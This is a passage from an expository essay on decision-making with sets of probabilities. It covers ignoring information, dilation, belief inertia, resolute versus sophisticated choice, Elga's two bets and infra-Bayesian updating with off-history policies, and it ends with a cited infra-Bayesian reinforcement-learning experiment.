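In the bet on heads, if the bookie has to set q in advance, an agent that always accepts gains 0.1 on average, whatever q is. A bookie who can wait sets q = 0 after "agree" and q = 1 after "disagree". The coin then never lands heads, so an agent that accepts loses 0.4 every time and should refuse this bookie's bet.

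But the bookie has made a fair coin land tails every time, which no distribution in the original set allows. His strategy corresponds to a distribution that pastes together the worst case after each answer, and this distribution belongs to the set's rectangular hull. Grünwald and Halpern note that letting the bookie choose late amounts to replacing the set with its hull. Conditioning is therefore the right strategy for an agent whose opponent can choose late, and such an agent should plan with the hull from the start.

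They acknowledge that most agents face no bookie and use maximin only because they don't know which distribution is correct. Here, announcing the answer changes nothing about Y, so the game in which the bookie chooses first is the better model. The other game would suit an agent whose opponent could respond to the announcement, but then X would no longer be a fair coin.

### Ignoring what one has learned

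The best plan for the bet is to ignore the answer. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that ignoring information is often sensible when its relevance is unknown. In their example, a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor has no idea whether it is, or where. Grünwald and Halpern suggest that many doctors would ignore the address.

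Suppose the doctor knows that 2/3 of such patients have flu, and that her loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a correct one. (The 2/3 comes from a more abstract example of theirs.) If she ignores the address and always diagnoses flu, her expected loss is 1/3. If she instead conditions every distribution on the address, the probability of flu can be anything from 0 to 1, wherever the patient lives. To minimize her worst-case expected loss, she would then have to choose the diagnosis by tossing a coin, which gives an expected loss of 1/2.

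Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation gives the best worst case if the payoffs depend only on the quantity of interest and the set contains every joint distribution that fits the known probabilities of that quantity. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, they prove that a weaker condition on the set is enough. For each distribution over the quantity that the set allows, some member of the set must have that distribution and make the observation independent of the quantity.

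The bet on heads meets this condition because "agree" is independent of heads when q = 1/2. Under that distribution, no policy can gain more than 0.1 on average. Always accepting the bet gains 0.1 under every distribution, so no policy has a better worst case.

Ignoring an observation also has an advantage called *reliability*. When the odds of the quantity of interest are known and the payoffs don't depend on the observation, the agent's average loss equals the loss it expects, whichever distribution is correct. The agent may miss a chance to do better, but it won't overestimate how well it is doing.

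An agent that knows how the observation relates to what it cares about should use that knowledge, so these results are not a general recommendation to ignore evidence. In some problems, the best plan comes neither from ignoring the observation nor from conditioning on it. Grünwald and Halpern show this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat, and the contestant can then stay or switch. The car is equally likely to be behind each door, but the contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats.

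They add a small cost to switching, which their formula charges only when the switch fails. With a loss of 1 for ending up with a goat and an extra cost of 0.1 for switching to one, the results are:

| Method | What the contestant does | Worst-case expected loss before a door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | Always switches | 0.37 |
| Prior-by-prior updating | Switches with probability 0.48 | 0.52 |
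| Ignoring which door opened | Always stays | 0.67 |

This choice also depends on the off-history policy. Suppose the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 2. If the contestant would have switched after door 3, the worst case is 0.37 for switching and 0.70 for staying. If the contestant would have stayed after door 3, the worst case is 0.70 for switching and 0.67 for staying.

Replacing the set with a convenient single prior also has drawbacks. Before the doctor has seen any other patients, a uniform prior over the possible relationships leads her to ignore the address anyway. Once she has a few cases, it can lead her to see a pattern where none exists. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's calculations, two outcomes are equally likely, the observation is irrelevant, and one kind of error carries 1.4 times the loss of the other. After four cases, the Bayesian's expected loss is about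 14% higher than if she had ignored the observation. But if the observation perfectly predicts the outcome, the Bayesian soon learns this, while someone who ignores it is still wrong half the time.

Other researchers judge the conflict between the plan and the later choice differently. Grünwald and Halpern report that Teddy Seidenfeld regards it as a problem for maximin in general, and that he counts an agent's willingness to pay to avoid information as evidence against applying maximin after conditioning. Thomas Augustin thinks there are good arguments for both the plan and the later choice. Grünwald and Halpern prefer following the plan or ignoring the information, though they accept that minimising regret may sometimes be more appropriate.

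### Is dilation a defect?

Some critics think dilation shows that sets of probabilities are a poor model of belief, because no observation should be guaranteed to leave a person more ignorant about an event. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation can occur only if the evidence leaves open some dependence between the event and what the agent learns, meaning that at least one distribution in the set makes the two dependent.

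Their measure of dependence is the probability that both events occur, divided by the product of their separate probabilities, so that it equals 1 when the events are independent. For heads and "agree", it is

(q/2)/((1/2) × (1/2)) = 2q.

This ranges from 0 to 2 and equals 1 only when q = 1/2. So the coin is independent of Y but not, in general, of whether it agrees with Y. "Agree" is strong evidence for heads if Y almost always occurs, and for tails if Y almost never does. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most striking examples of dilation seem paradoxical because the argument treats the events as independent in one part and allows them to interact in another.

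The answer rules out two of the four combinations of X and Y. Voorbraak (2013), in *Probabilistic Belief Change*, distinguishes uncertainty, which he measures using entropy, from ignorance, which he measures by the average gap between upper and lower probabilities. Conditioning mainly reduces uncertainty and can increase ignorance. He calls his measures provisional, but the distinction fits this case. After "agree", the agent knows that the coin landed heads if and only if Y occurred, so its ignorance about Y becomes ignorance about the coin.

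Grünwald and Halpern propose a different test, based on calibration. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. To extend this to sets of probabilities, they group all the observations that lead to the same updated set, and compare that set with the one the agent would get by conditioning only on the group. In the bet on heads, the updated probabilities of heads range from 0 to 1 after either answer. Conditioning on "agree or disagree" leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, so prior-by-prior updating fails the test, while ignoring the answer passes. They prove that prior-by-prior updating also passes if the set is convex and rectangular.

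A defender of the interval can reply that the test mixes different kinds of evidence. If q is 0.9, the coin lands heads in 90% of the cases where the answer is "agree" and in 10% of the cases where it is "disagree". An agent that says 1/2 each time is right only on average. The interval better describes what the agent knows about a particular answer, but it doesn't show that if a value of q makes the bet bad after one answer, it makes the bet good after the other.

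Dilation can therefore be a reasonable change of belief and still lead to a bad decision. Grünwald and Halpern similarly find dilation reasonable in some cases but a bad fit with maximin. More data will not always remove dilation, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that it also appears asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models.

### Evidence that never changes the set

A separate problem with prior-by-prior updating is *belief inertia*, in which an agent who starts out completely ignorant cannot learn. Hill describes a venture capitalist considering a drug based on an untested technology. The investor thinks the drug's cure rate could be anything from 0 to 1 and has to decide how to respond to early trials.

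Suppose each distribution in her set assigns the drug a fixed cure rate and treats patients as independent. If 75 of the first 100 patients recover, conditioning changes none of these rates and removes only those of exactly 0 and 1, so she is almost as ignorant as before. The results are vastly less probable under a rate of 0.01 than under a rate of 0.75, but she loses this information when she rescales each distribution separately. Pires concedes that the rule can seem extreme because it keeps distributions that gave very little probability to what happened.

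Bradley argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs, and the distributions he calls learning priors show why. After h heads in n tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, such a prior gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

(γλ + h)/(λ + n),

where γ is the initial probability of heads and λ measures how slowly the prior responds to evidence. Take the set with λ = 2 and every γ between 0 and 1. It starts with the whole range from 0 to 1, but after 75 heads in 100 tosses, the range is only from about 0.74 to 0.75. If the set also includes every larger value of λ, the range never shrinks, because some priors are too stubborn to learn from any fixed amount of data. An agent can therefore begin with no opinion about the next toss and still learn, provided that it limits how stubborn its priors can be.

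Hill changes the update rule instead. He represents an agent's beliefs by nested sets of probability distributions. Larger sets represent weaker claims, which the agent holds with more confidence. Each set has a probability threshold, which is lower for larger sets. After observing an event A, the agent keeps the distributions in each set that gave A at least the threshold probability, and conditions them on A. If none remain, it drops the set. Hill compares the thresholds to significance levels in statistics and shows how to infer them from the agent's preferences.

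In the earlier example, an agent with no opinion about two hypotheses observes something that had a 99% chance under one and a 1% chance under the other. With a threshold of 0.05, Hill's rule removes every distribution that gave the favoured hypothesis less than about a 4% chance beforehand, so that hypothesis's updated probability is at least 0.81. A threshold of 0.5 raises this minimum to 0.99. A threshold of zero gives prior-by-prior updating, and the highest threshold that any distribution meets gives maximum likelihood updating.

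Hill's rule can also deal with surprises. An investor may have a precise model of the market but limited confidence in it. If a financial crisis occurs that was almost impossible under the model, the investor drops the model and falls back on a larger set of alternatives, whereas an investor who conditioned would keep the model.

Thresholds do not help with the bet on heads. Every distribution in that set gave "agree" a probability of 1/2, so a threshold keeps either all of them or none. If it keeps them all, the agent still refuses the bet after either answer.

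## Should an agent be bound by branches that did not occur?

In the coin example with a bonus of 0.1 for saying "heads" on heads, an agent that conditions every distribution plans to say "tails" whatever the coin shows, then says "heads" when it sees heads. It can handle this conflict in three ways. A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow it, but later does whatever looks best then. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will actually follow. Siniscalchi favours this approach, called consistent planning. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan and sticks to it, even when its conditioned distributions favour something else.

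Suppose the agent can pay 0.05 before the flip to answer without seeing the coin. Answering "tails" then guarantees 0.5, or 0.45 after the fee.

| Agent | Pays the fee? | Answer if the coin shows heads | Worst-case expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | "heads" | 0.3 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | "tails" | 0.45 |
| Resolute | No | "tails" | 0.5 |

All three say "tails" if the coin shows tails. The naive agent turns down the offer because it expects to carry out a plan worth 0.5. The sophisticated agent pays because it knows it will otherwise end up with 0.3.

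Naive agents can even pay for nothing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a working version of the article that Siniscalchi answered, give an example using Ellsberg's urn. The agent can bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee to wait for the announcement and then choose between red and blue, with yellow winning either way. It pays the fee because it plans to bet on blue, but when it hears "not yellow", it bets on red instead. Whatever the colour of the marble, it gets the same result as the free bet, minus the fee. Siniscalchi agrees that this is irrational, so the dispute is about the other two.

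An infra-Bayesian agent gives the same answers as the resolute agent without having to overrule its own preferences. Its updated ranking already favours "tails", because that ranking includes what the agent would have earned on tails. Including those earnings is the step that needs defending.

### Risks already borne

In 1989, Mark Machina defended taking account of branches that did not occur, for agents that violate expected utility theory when the odds are known. As Hanany and Klibanoff explain his view, such an agent's preferences are not separable across events, so a consistent update has to depend on more than the event the agent has observed. Machina objected that a consequentialist, by ignoring the rest of the decision tree, treats a risk the agent has already borne as if it had never existed. He saw no more reason to ignore that risk than for someone who likes variety to ignore last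 night's dinner when choosing tonight's.

His example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either outright. She tosses, and the child who loses asks her to toss again, pointing out that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to someone outright. She refuses because that child has already had a chance.

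The arithmetic is the same as in the coin example if the mother ranks arrangements by the chance of whichever child does worse, although this story involves no set of probabilities. Giving the treat to the winner leaves each child with an overall chance of 1/2. Tossing again would leave the winner with 1/4 and the loser with 3/4, which she ranks lower. A mother who ignored the first toss would give the loser a chance of 0 if she handed over the treat and 1/2 if she tossed again, so she would go on tossing forever. Her choice also depends on what she would have done had the coin landed the other way. If she would still have given the treat to the child who actually won, giving it to that child now would leave the loser with no overall chance, so she should give it to the loser.

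The example is persuasive partly because a parent can still value a fair procedure afterwards. If the result is described as "this child gets the treat after a fair toss", the mother needs no information about other branches. The coin example is harder to redescribe this way, because the 0.5 that the agent credits to COPY is expected reward from the coin landing tails. The coin landed heads, so nobody will ever receive that reward.

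Edward McClennen's 1990 book defends resolute choice by its results. In the table above, the resolute agent secures 0.5 without buying a device to restrain itself. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, reports that defenders of resolute choice appeal to situations in which people who keep to their plans satisfy their desires better than others do. He sides with Michael Bratman, who adapted an old objection to rule utilitarianism. If the point of a rule is to produce good results, following it when breaking it would do better seems like superstition.

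Bratman's objection depends on what counts as "better". Once the coin has landed heads, "heads" is better by the conditioned distributions, but "tails" is better by the original ranking. The objection works here only if the conditioned distributions are the right standard after the coin has landed, and an infra-Bayesian denies that they are.

### Is this like honouring a sunk cost?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a consistent agent with Ellsberg's preferences makes a mistake that economics teachers warn students about. In their example, with the colours changed to match those used here, a winning bet pays 10. The agent can first pay S so that yellow also pays 10. Someone then announces whether the marble is yellow, and if it isn't, the agent bets on red or blue.

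If the agent pays S, its best plan is to bet on blue, which guarantees 20/3 − S. If it doesn't pay, its best plan is to bet on red, which guarantees 10/3. So it pays a price of 3 and later bets on blue, but it refuses a price of 4 and later bets on red. In both cases yellow has been ruled out by the time the agent bets, and the only difference is that the agent who paid is 3 poorer. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call a choice rational if the person who made it would stand by it after seeing it analyzed, and they think anyone should be embarrassed to choose this way.

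However, the agent changes its bet because of what yellow would have paid, not because of the price. If it got the prize on yellow for free, it would still bet on blue, and if it paid 3 and got nothing in return, it would bet on red. Under maximin, a cost that lowers every payoff by the same amount doesn't affect the choice. Siniscalchi similarly points out that one can set the price to zero, look at the two situations separately, and find the same preferences in each. One can still object that the bet shouldn't depend on what yellow would have paid, but that is just the objection that the agent violates consequentialism, and the comparison with sunk costs adds nothing to it.

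### Siniscalchi's case for sophisticated choice

Siniscalchi accepts the test of embarrassment but applies it earlier. In his view, a theorist should let people reconsider their preferences for as long as they like and then accept the preferences they end up with, even if someone still prefers one bet before the announcement and another after it.

He also denies that a sophisticated agent dislikes information when it pays to avoid it. Suppose an agent must choose between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on blue, for a prize of 10, and may first ask whether the marble is yellow. Without asking, it does best with "red or yellow", which guarantees 10/3. If it could ask and commit to a plan, it would take blue after "not yellow" and "red or yellow" after "yellow", which guarantees 20/3, so the information is worth 10/3 to an agent that can commit. A sophisticated agent that can't commit knows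 that it will choose "red or yellow" whatever it hears, so it gains nothing by asking.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein allow that a smoker may sensibly flush away his cigarettes, since he can't reason himself out of the craving. They see no such excuse here, because the agent constructed its own model of uncertainty and can change it if it dislikes the results. Siniscalchi agrees that the agent can discard a model, but replies that the agent in question has thought it over and still has these preferences. He sees no useful way to distinguish cravings that one may guard against from preferences that one must eliminate.

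Siniscalchi is less comfortable with giving up consequentialism, and gives an example he considers better than the sunk cost. Suppose the urn holds thirty red marbles and at most thirty blue ones, and someone announces "not yellow". If yellow pays nothing, the agent's best plan is to bet on red, and the version of Hanany and Klibanoff's rule that keeps as many distributions as possible lets it keep them all. If yellow pays the prize, betting on blue is among its best plans, but to carry out that plan it must drop every distribution except the one that makes the three colours equally likely. The agent is therefore unsure of the probabilities only in the first case, although it has heard the same announcement in both. Since Ellsberg, economists have understood this kind of uncertainty as depending on how much information someone has, so Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback of requiring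 consistency.

An infra-Bayesian agent would keep all the distributions in both cases, so its stored description of the urn would no longer depend on the yellow prize. This only partly answers him, because the agent's behaviour would still depend on that prize. If yellow pays 1, the constants make the updated agent value bets on red and blue exactly as if each colour had a probability of 1/2, as long as no bet pays more than 1.

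Siniscalchi prefers sophisticated choice because it keeps consequentialism and allows any attitude to uncertainty. The drawback is that a sophisticated agent may be willing to pay for commitment. Siniscalchi's argument defends sophisticated agents well against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that they are better off than resolute ones, and a resolute agent that has thought things over could use the same defence. In a comment in the same journal issue, Klaus Nehring argues that rational choice under this kind of uncertainty aims at robustness, and that robust choice depends on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

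### Elga's two bets

Philosophers have had a similar argument about a case in which the agent observes nothing at all. Elga imagines someone offering an agent two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

The agent cares only about money, knows from the start that it will be offered both bets, and doesn't change its opinion about H between the offers. Accepting both earns $5 for certain. Elga takes it as obvious that no perfectly rational agent would reject both, and admits that he has no further argument for this.

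An agent with a single probability for H always has reason to accept at least one of the bets, because Bet A is favourable when the probability is below 60% and Bet B is favourable when it is above 40%. Suppose instead that the probabilities for H in the agent's set range from 10% to 80%. Under a permissive rule such as E-admissibility, which allows any option that is best according to some member of the set, the agent may reject Bet A because rejecting it is best if H has a probability of 80%. It may then reject Bet B because rejecting it is best if H has a probability of 10%. The agent has then turned down a guaranteed $5 without breaking the rule. Elga considers several ways to repair this, finds fault with each, and concludes that rational agents have single probabilities.

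He originally counted maximin among the rules that fail. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew this, crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the worst cases in dollars:

| | Accept Bet B | Reject Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting Bet A | 5 | −5 |
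| After rejecting Bet A | −7.5 | 0 |

A sophisticated maximin agent foresees that it will accept Bet B only if it has accepted Bet A. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to 5 and rejecting it leads to 0, so it accepts both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga mistakenly ignores how the value of accepting Bet A depends on how likely the agent is to accept Bet B afterwards. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga assumes too much, and that an agent with a set of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

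Mahtani is not satisfied with this escape. If you have no precise probability for rain in London on a distant New Year's Day, whether you would pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains may depend on a whim. She thinks such instability is typical of people whose probabilities are imprecise, and someone who can't predict her own response to Bet B can't reason backwards from it. This is a serious problem for maximin as a description of people, but less of one for an agent that follows maximin, because the table determines what that agent will do.

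### Do the replies to Elga depend on other branches?

Defenders of permissive rules need some other way to rule out rejecting both bets. Elga discusses three proposals that would do it without forcing the agent to bet as if it had a single probability:

- **Narrowing.** Acting changes the agent's probabilities. Rejecting Bet A narrows the range for H to between 60% and 80%, so the agent will then accept Bet B.
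- **Planning.** When the agent rejects Bet A, it also forms a plan to accept Bet B, and it keeps to that plan.
- **Sequences.** Each rejection is permissible by itself, but rejecting both is an irrational sequence.

Elga objects to narrowing because it would require someone who puts on a rain poncho to become more confident of rain, even though her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules are open to a similar objection.

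Elga argues against the other two with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has rejected Bet A and is now considering Bet B. In another, she is considering Bet B but nobody ever offered her Bet A. Accepting or rejecting Bet B has the same monetary consequences in both situations, and her opinion about rain is the same, so Elga concludes that she can't be rationally required to accept in one and free to reject in the other. He adds that if breaking a plan doesn't bother her, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

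Sally's case shows that the planning and sequence proposals rely on a branch that did not occur, while the maximin reply does not. An agent that has accepted Bet A still holds it, and the bet will pay out on the branch the agent is on, so a consequentialist can count it too. Under the planning and sequence proposals, Sally has to accept Bet B because of a bet she has already refused. That refusal matters only because she could once have had both bets, a possibility she closed off herself. This commitment is explicit in the planning proposal. It is less visible in the sequence proposal, which counts the second refusal as permissible but still requires Sally to check what she did before.

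With a small change to the example, maximin no longer avoids the problem. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, independent of H, and offers the agent only Bet A if it lands tails and only Bet B if it lands heads. Let q be the probability of H, still between 0.1 and 0.8.

| On tails | On heads | Expected gain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept Bet A | Accept Bet B | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept Bet A | Reject Bet B | 7.5 − 12.5q | −2.5 |
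| Reject Bet A | Accept Bet B | 12.5q − 5 | −3.75 |
| Reject Bet A | Reject Bet B | 0 | 0 |

An agent that conditions and applies maximin now rejects whichever bet it is offered. Predicting its own behaviour doesn't help, because it never holds both bets at once. To secure the 2.5, it must accept Bet B on heads because it would have accepted Bet A on tails. If Sally saw heads, she would face the same offer as if Bet B had been the only bet from the start. By Elga's reasoning, she should treat the two cases alike. For someone who cares only about the money she will receive, his principle is consequentialism.

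Elga's premise is also less convincing in this version. Accepting every offer no longer guarantees $5, since the agent gets only one bet and may lose $10 on it. Accepting is better only on average, though this holds under every distribution in the set. Someone could consistently find it absurd to reject both of Elga's original bets but not absurd to reject whichever bet is offered here.

A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, endorses Elga's conclusion. It uses that conclusion to dismiss a worry, based on imprecise probabilities, that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another. One commenter defended imprecise probabilities by reasoning backwards from Bet B. Another replied that this works only if the agent treats Bet B differently depending on whether it accepted Bet A, which they said Sally's case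 forbids. But Sally's case compares rejecting Bet A with never being offered it. An agent that has accepted Bet A faces different monetary consequences, so Elga's principle allows it to choose differently. The reply is stronger against permissive rules, which leave the choice about Bet B open and so give the agent nothing to reason backwards from.

### Why should a later self defer to an earlier one?

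A reader of the introduction to infra-Bayesianism raised the same doubt about the coin example. The earlier self prefers "tails" if the coin lands heads, while the later self is indifferent. The reader asked why the earlier self should be considered right and the later one wrong, since the later indifference could equally be evidence against the earlier view.

Kosoy answered that one can ask the same about Bayes' rule. If a prior is subjective, why should a person's present beliefs be related in any particular way to their past beliefs? Some people deny that they should. Kosoy still finds it worth asking what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions and make later selves act well by its standards. With a single probability distribution, this leads to Bayes' rule, and with a set of distributions it leads to the infra-Bayesian update.

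This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts Bayes' rule because of dynamic consistency, which Hanany and Klibanoff call its primary justification. It is weaker against someone who also values Bayes' rule for satisfying consequentialism. A Bayesian who has seen heads can defend her choice without mentioning tails, so she can follow her earlier plan without giving up anything she cares about now. The infra-Bayesian agent cannot defend its choice this way. One can therefore consistently accept Bayes' rule and reject the infra-Bayesian update.

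Kosoy's other reason comes from learning theory. Researchers judge a learning algorithm by a *regret bound*, a limit on how far its expected reward can fall short of the best policy's. They calculate this expectation from the point before the agent has observed anything, so an algorithm designed to meet such a bound should stay consistent with that starting point. This gives a good reason to want the update to the designer, and to anyone who chooses now how she will reason later. An agent that has already seen heads has this reason only if it also wants to do well by the standard of the bound.

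Kosoy also allows for exceptions. The earlier self may have grounds to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance if the agent will learn the results of computations it has not yet run. The agent's beliefs about the outside world can then change in ways the usual rule doesn't allow, although the rule applies again if we count those results as evidence.

Another reader doubted that full consistency is worth the effort for an agent with limited reasoning ability. Arguments for consistency often rely on someone exploiting the agent's changes of mind, and where nobody can do that, avoiding a little inconsistency may not justify the extra computation. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, but she accepted that a practical algorithm might use a simpler update.

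## Which off-history policy should be assumed, and can a real agent know it?

After an infra-Bayesian update, an agent ranks its options as it earlier ranked the complete policies containing them, but only among policies with the same off-history part, so the agent has to assume what that part is. More than one assumption can look right from every branch, and an agent that makes the wrong one can do worse than if it had conditioned each distribution separately.

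### Plans that confirm themselves

A policy is *self-consistent* if the agent's action on every branch is at least as good as any alternative, given what the policy does on the other branches. In the coin example, always saying "tails" is self-consistent and guarantees 0.5. Always saying "heads" is also self-consistent, but it guarantees only 0.25. Switching to "tails" only when the coin shows heads would lower the guarantee to 0. Switching only when the coin shows tails would leave it at 0.25, because the worst environment is REVERSE HEADS, where the answer on tails makes no difference.

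The agent can avoid this plan by breaking the tie sensibly. On tails, saying "tails" pays more than saying "heads" in COPY and the same in REVERSE HEADS, so it is the safer choice. Once the agent says "tails" there, it should say "tails" on heads too. But this doesn't work in the earlier variation where REVERSE HEADS pays 0.4 for saying "tails" on tails, because there is no tie to break.

An agent that can randomise has infinitely many self-consistent plans. With the original rewards, let y be the probability of saying "tails" on tails and x the probability of saying "heads" on heads. The expected reward is 0.5y + 0.5x in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5x in REVERSE HEADS. For any y, the best x is 0.75 − 0.5y, which makes the two rewards equal. Given that x, lowering y would reduce the worst-case reward, and raising y would increase the reward only in COPY, leaving the worst case unchanged. So every y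 from 0 to 1 belongs to a self-consistent plan, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.375 + 0.25y. These guarantees range from 0.375 to 0.625.

With a single probability, and an environment that doesn't respond to the policy itself, a plan that is best on each branch is also best overall, because the agent can maximise each branch's contribution separately. With a set of probabilities, this can fail because the value function has a kink where the worst environment changes, and improving the plan there can require changing both answers at once. The smooth ambiguity model averages over the environments instead of taking the worst one, so it has no such kink. If an agent using that model can randomise in the coin example, any plan that is best on each branch is also best overall.

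### What a false assumption costs

Suppose the coin shows heads and the agent believes it would have said "tails" on tails, but it would really have said "heads". It gives COPY a constant of 0.5 after the update and so says "tails". It believes this completes a policy worth 0.5, but its actual policy is to say "heads" on tails and "tails" on heads. That policy never matches the coin and guarantees 0, the lowest value of the four policies. The opposite mistake loses less value. An agent that wrongly believes it would have said "heads" on tails says "heads" on heads, and ends up with a policy worth 0.25 instead of 0.5.

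If the agent can randomise, we can compare these mistakes with prior-by-prior updating, under which it says "heads" on heads half the time:

| What the agent does after heads | Guarantee if it would say "tails" on tails | Guarantee if it would say "heads" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Updates with the correct assumption | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Conditions prior by prior | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Updates with the opposite assumption | 0.375 | 0.125 |

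More generally, if the agent assumes a probability y′ of saying "tails" on tails and the true probability is y, it loses 0.25 times the gap between them. Prior-by-prior updating leads to the same choice as assuming a probability of 1/2, so the infra-Bayesian update does better in this example only if y′ is closer to y than 1/2 is. If the agent would certainly have said "tails", any assumption above 1/2 does better. If it would have said "tails" with probability 0.6, the assumption has to lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and anything outside that range does worse than prior-by-prior updating.

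### What should the agent assume?

The obvious candidate is the policy that was optimal at the outset. An agent that assumes this policy, and really would follow it on the other branches, always has an optimal way to continue. The other candidates are a prediction of what the agent would actually have done, a default policy fixed in advance, and a fixed payoff that ignores the agent's behaviour altogether. Without randomising, they give these results after heads:

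| Assumption about tails | Answer on heads | Guarantee if the agent would say "tails" on tails | Guarantee if it would say "heads" on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy | "tails" | 0.5 | 0 |
| A correct prediction | Depends on the prediction | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A default of "heads" | "heads" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A fixed payoff of 0 or 1 | Either | 0.25 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.25 |

If there are several optimal policies, the agent must also know which one it is following. Suppose REVERSE HEADS is replaced by REVERSE, which pays 1 if the answer differs from the coin and 0 if it matches. Always saying "tails" and always saying "heads" are now both optimal, since each earns 0.5 on average in both COPY and REVERSE. But if the agent follows one of these policies on heads and the other on tails, its answer either always matches the coin, which earns 0 in REVERSE, or never matches it, which earns 0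 in COPY. The agent therefore needs a rule that picks the same optimal policy on every branch.

An agent does better to predict its off-history behavior than to assume the optimal policy when it has reason to think it would not have followed that policy. The prediction gives the best available answer on the current branch, but it can also keep the agent in a poor self-consistent plan. If an agent correctly predicts that it would say "heads" in the tails branch, it has good reason to say "heads" in the heads branch too, and that answer may be why it would say "heads" in the tails branch.

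A default policy avoids this circularity because the agent doesn't have to work out what it would do. If the agent departs from the default on only one branch because another option looks better, the consistency theorem guarantees that the resulting policy is better than the default. The guarantee doesn't cover departures on several branches. With COPY and REVERSE, a default of always matching the coin is worth 0. After heads, the agent sees that switching to "tails" would raise this to 0.5, and after tails, switching to "heads" would do the same. It switches in both cases, so it never matches the coin, and its policy is still worth 0.

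An agent that has no idea what it would have done can also assume the worst about its own behaviour. In the original coin example, saying "heads" on heads guarantees 0.25 whatever the agent would have said on tails, while saying "tails" might guarantee nothing. The cautious agent therefore says "heads", just as it would with a default of "heads", and gives up 0.25 if it would in fact have said "tails" on tails.

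Assuming a fixed payoff on the other branches requires no self-knowledge, but in the coin example it leaves the same tie as prior-by-prior updating. It is reasonable only when the payoffs on those branches are known to be very good or very bad. The optimal policy is the natural assumption for a designer who decides what the agent does on every branch. A person who has often broken similar resolutions would be safer using a prediction of what they would actually do.

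### How much would the agent have to know?

The developers of infra-Bayesianism describe full knowledge of one's off-history policy as a theoretical gold standard that real agents do not meet. One reason is the size of a policy. Suppose the agent sees several coin flips and gives one of two answers after each, taking account of all the flips so far. The number of deterministic policies grows as follows:

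| Flips | Situations in which the agent must answer | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 30 | About 1.07 billion |
| 10 | 2,046 | A number with 616 digits |

By the tenth answer, the agent has been in ten of the 2,046 situations. The off-history policy covers the other 2,036.

An agent needn't store its off-history policy as a table. If a program determines its behaviour, the agent can run that program on observations it didn't make to find out what it would have done. But the program must produce those answers without first computing what the agent does on the present branch. Otherwise each calculation needs the other's result, and they either never finish or settle on whichever self-consistent plan they happen to reach.

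Assuming the optimal policy also has a more basic difficulty. To find the off-history part of that policy, the agent generally has to solve the whole problem, so updating doesn't save it the work of planning. It already knows what to do on the present branch and could follow the plan without updating. Updating is still useful if the agent wants to discard the original tree, or if an option turns up that it hadn't considered and that doesn't affect the other branches.

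Backward induction reduces that work, but only for rectangular sets. Enlarging a set to make it rectangular can lower what the agent can guarantee.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent that performs the update explicitly. The agent chooses from a finite list of policies and computes its off-event payoff with the function that scores complete histories. It stores only the corner points of its set of a-measures, which is enough because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and so never creates a new corner. The agent handles only *stateless* problems, in which every round offers the same choice. In a problem with several steps, it would need to know which histories its policy would have produced, as well as how to score them.

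The main experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better arm also carries some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to each. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true world. When 99% of worlds were risky, median regret was 9.6 both for the infra-Bayesian agent and for a Bayesian agent that had the correct prior and always chose the arm that looked best. When that Bayesian agent instead believed that only 1% of worlds were risky, its median regret was about 610. When only 1% of worlds really were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

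These results show that caution helps an agent whose prior would otherwise be badly wrong, and how much it hurts performance when the danger is rare. They don't show how much the off-history constants contribute, because the comparison doesn't include a maximin agent that conditions prior by prior. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

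### Learning without the update

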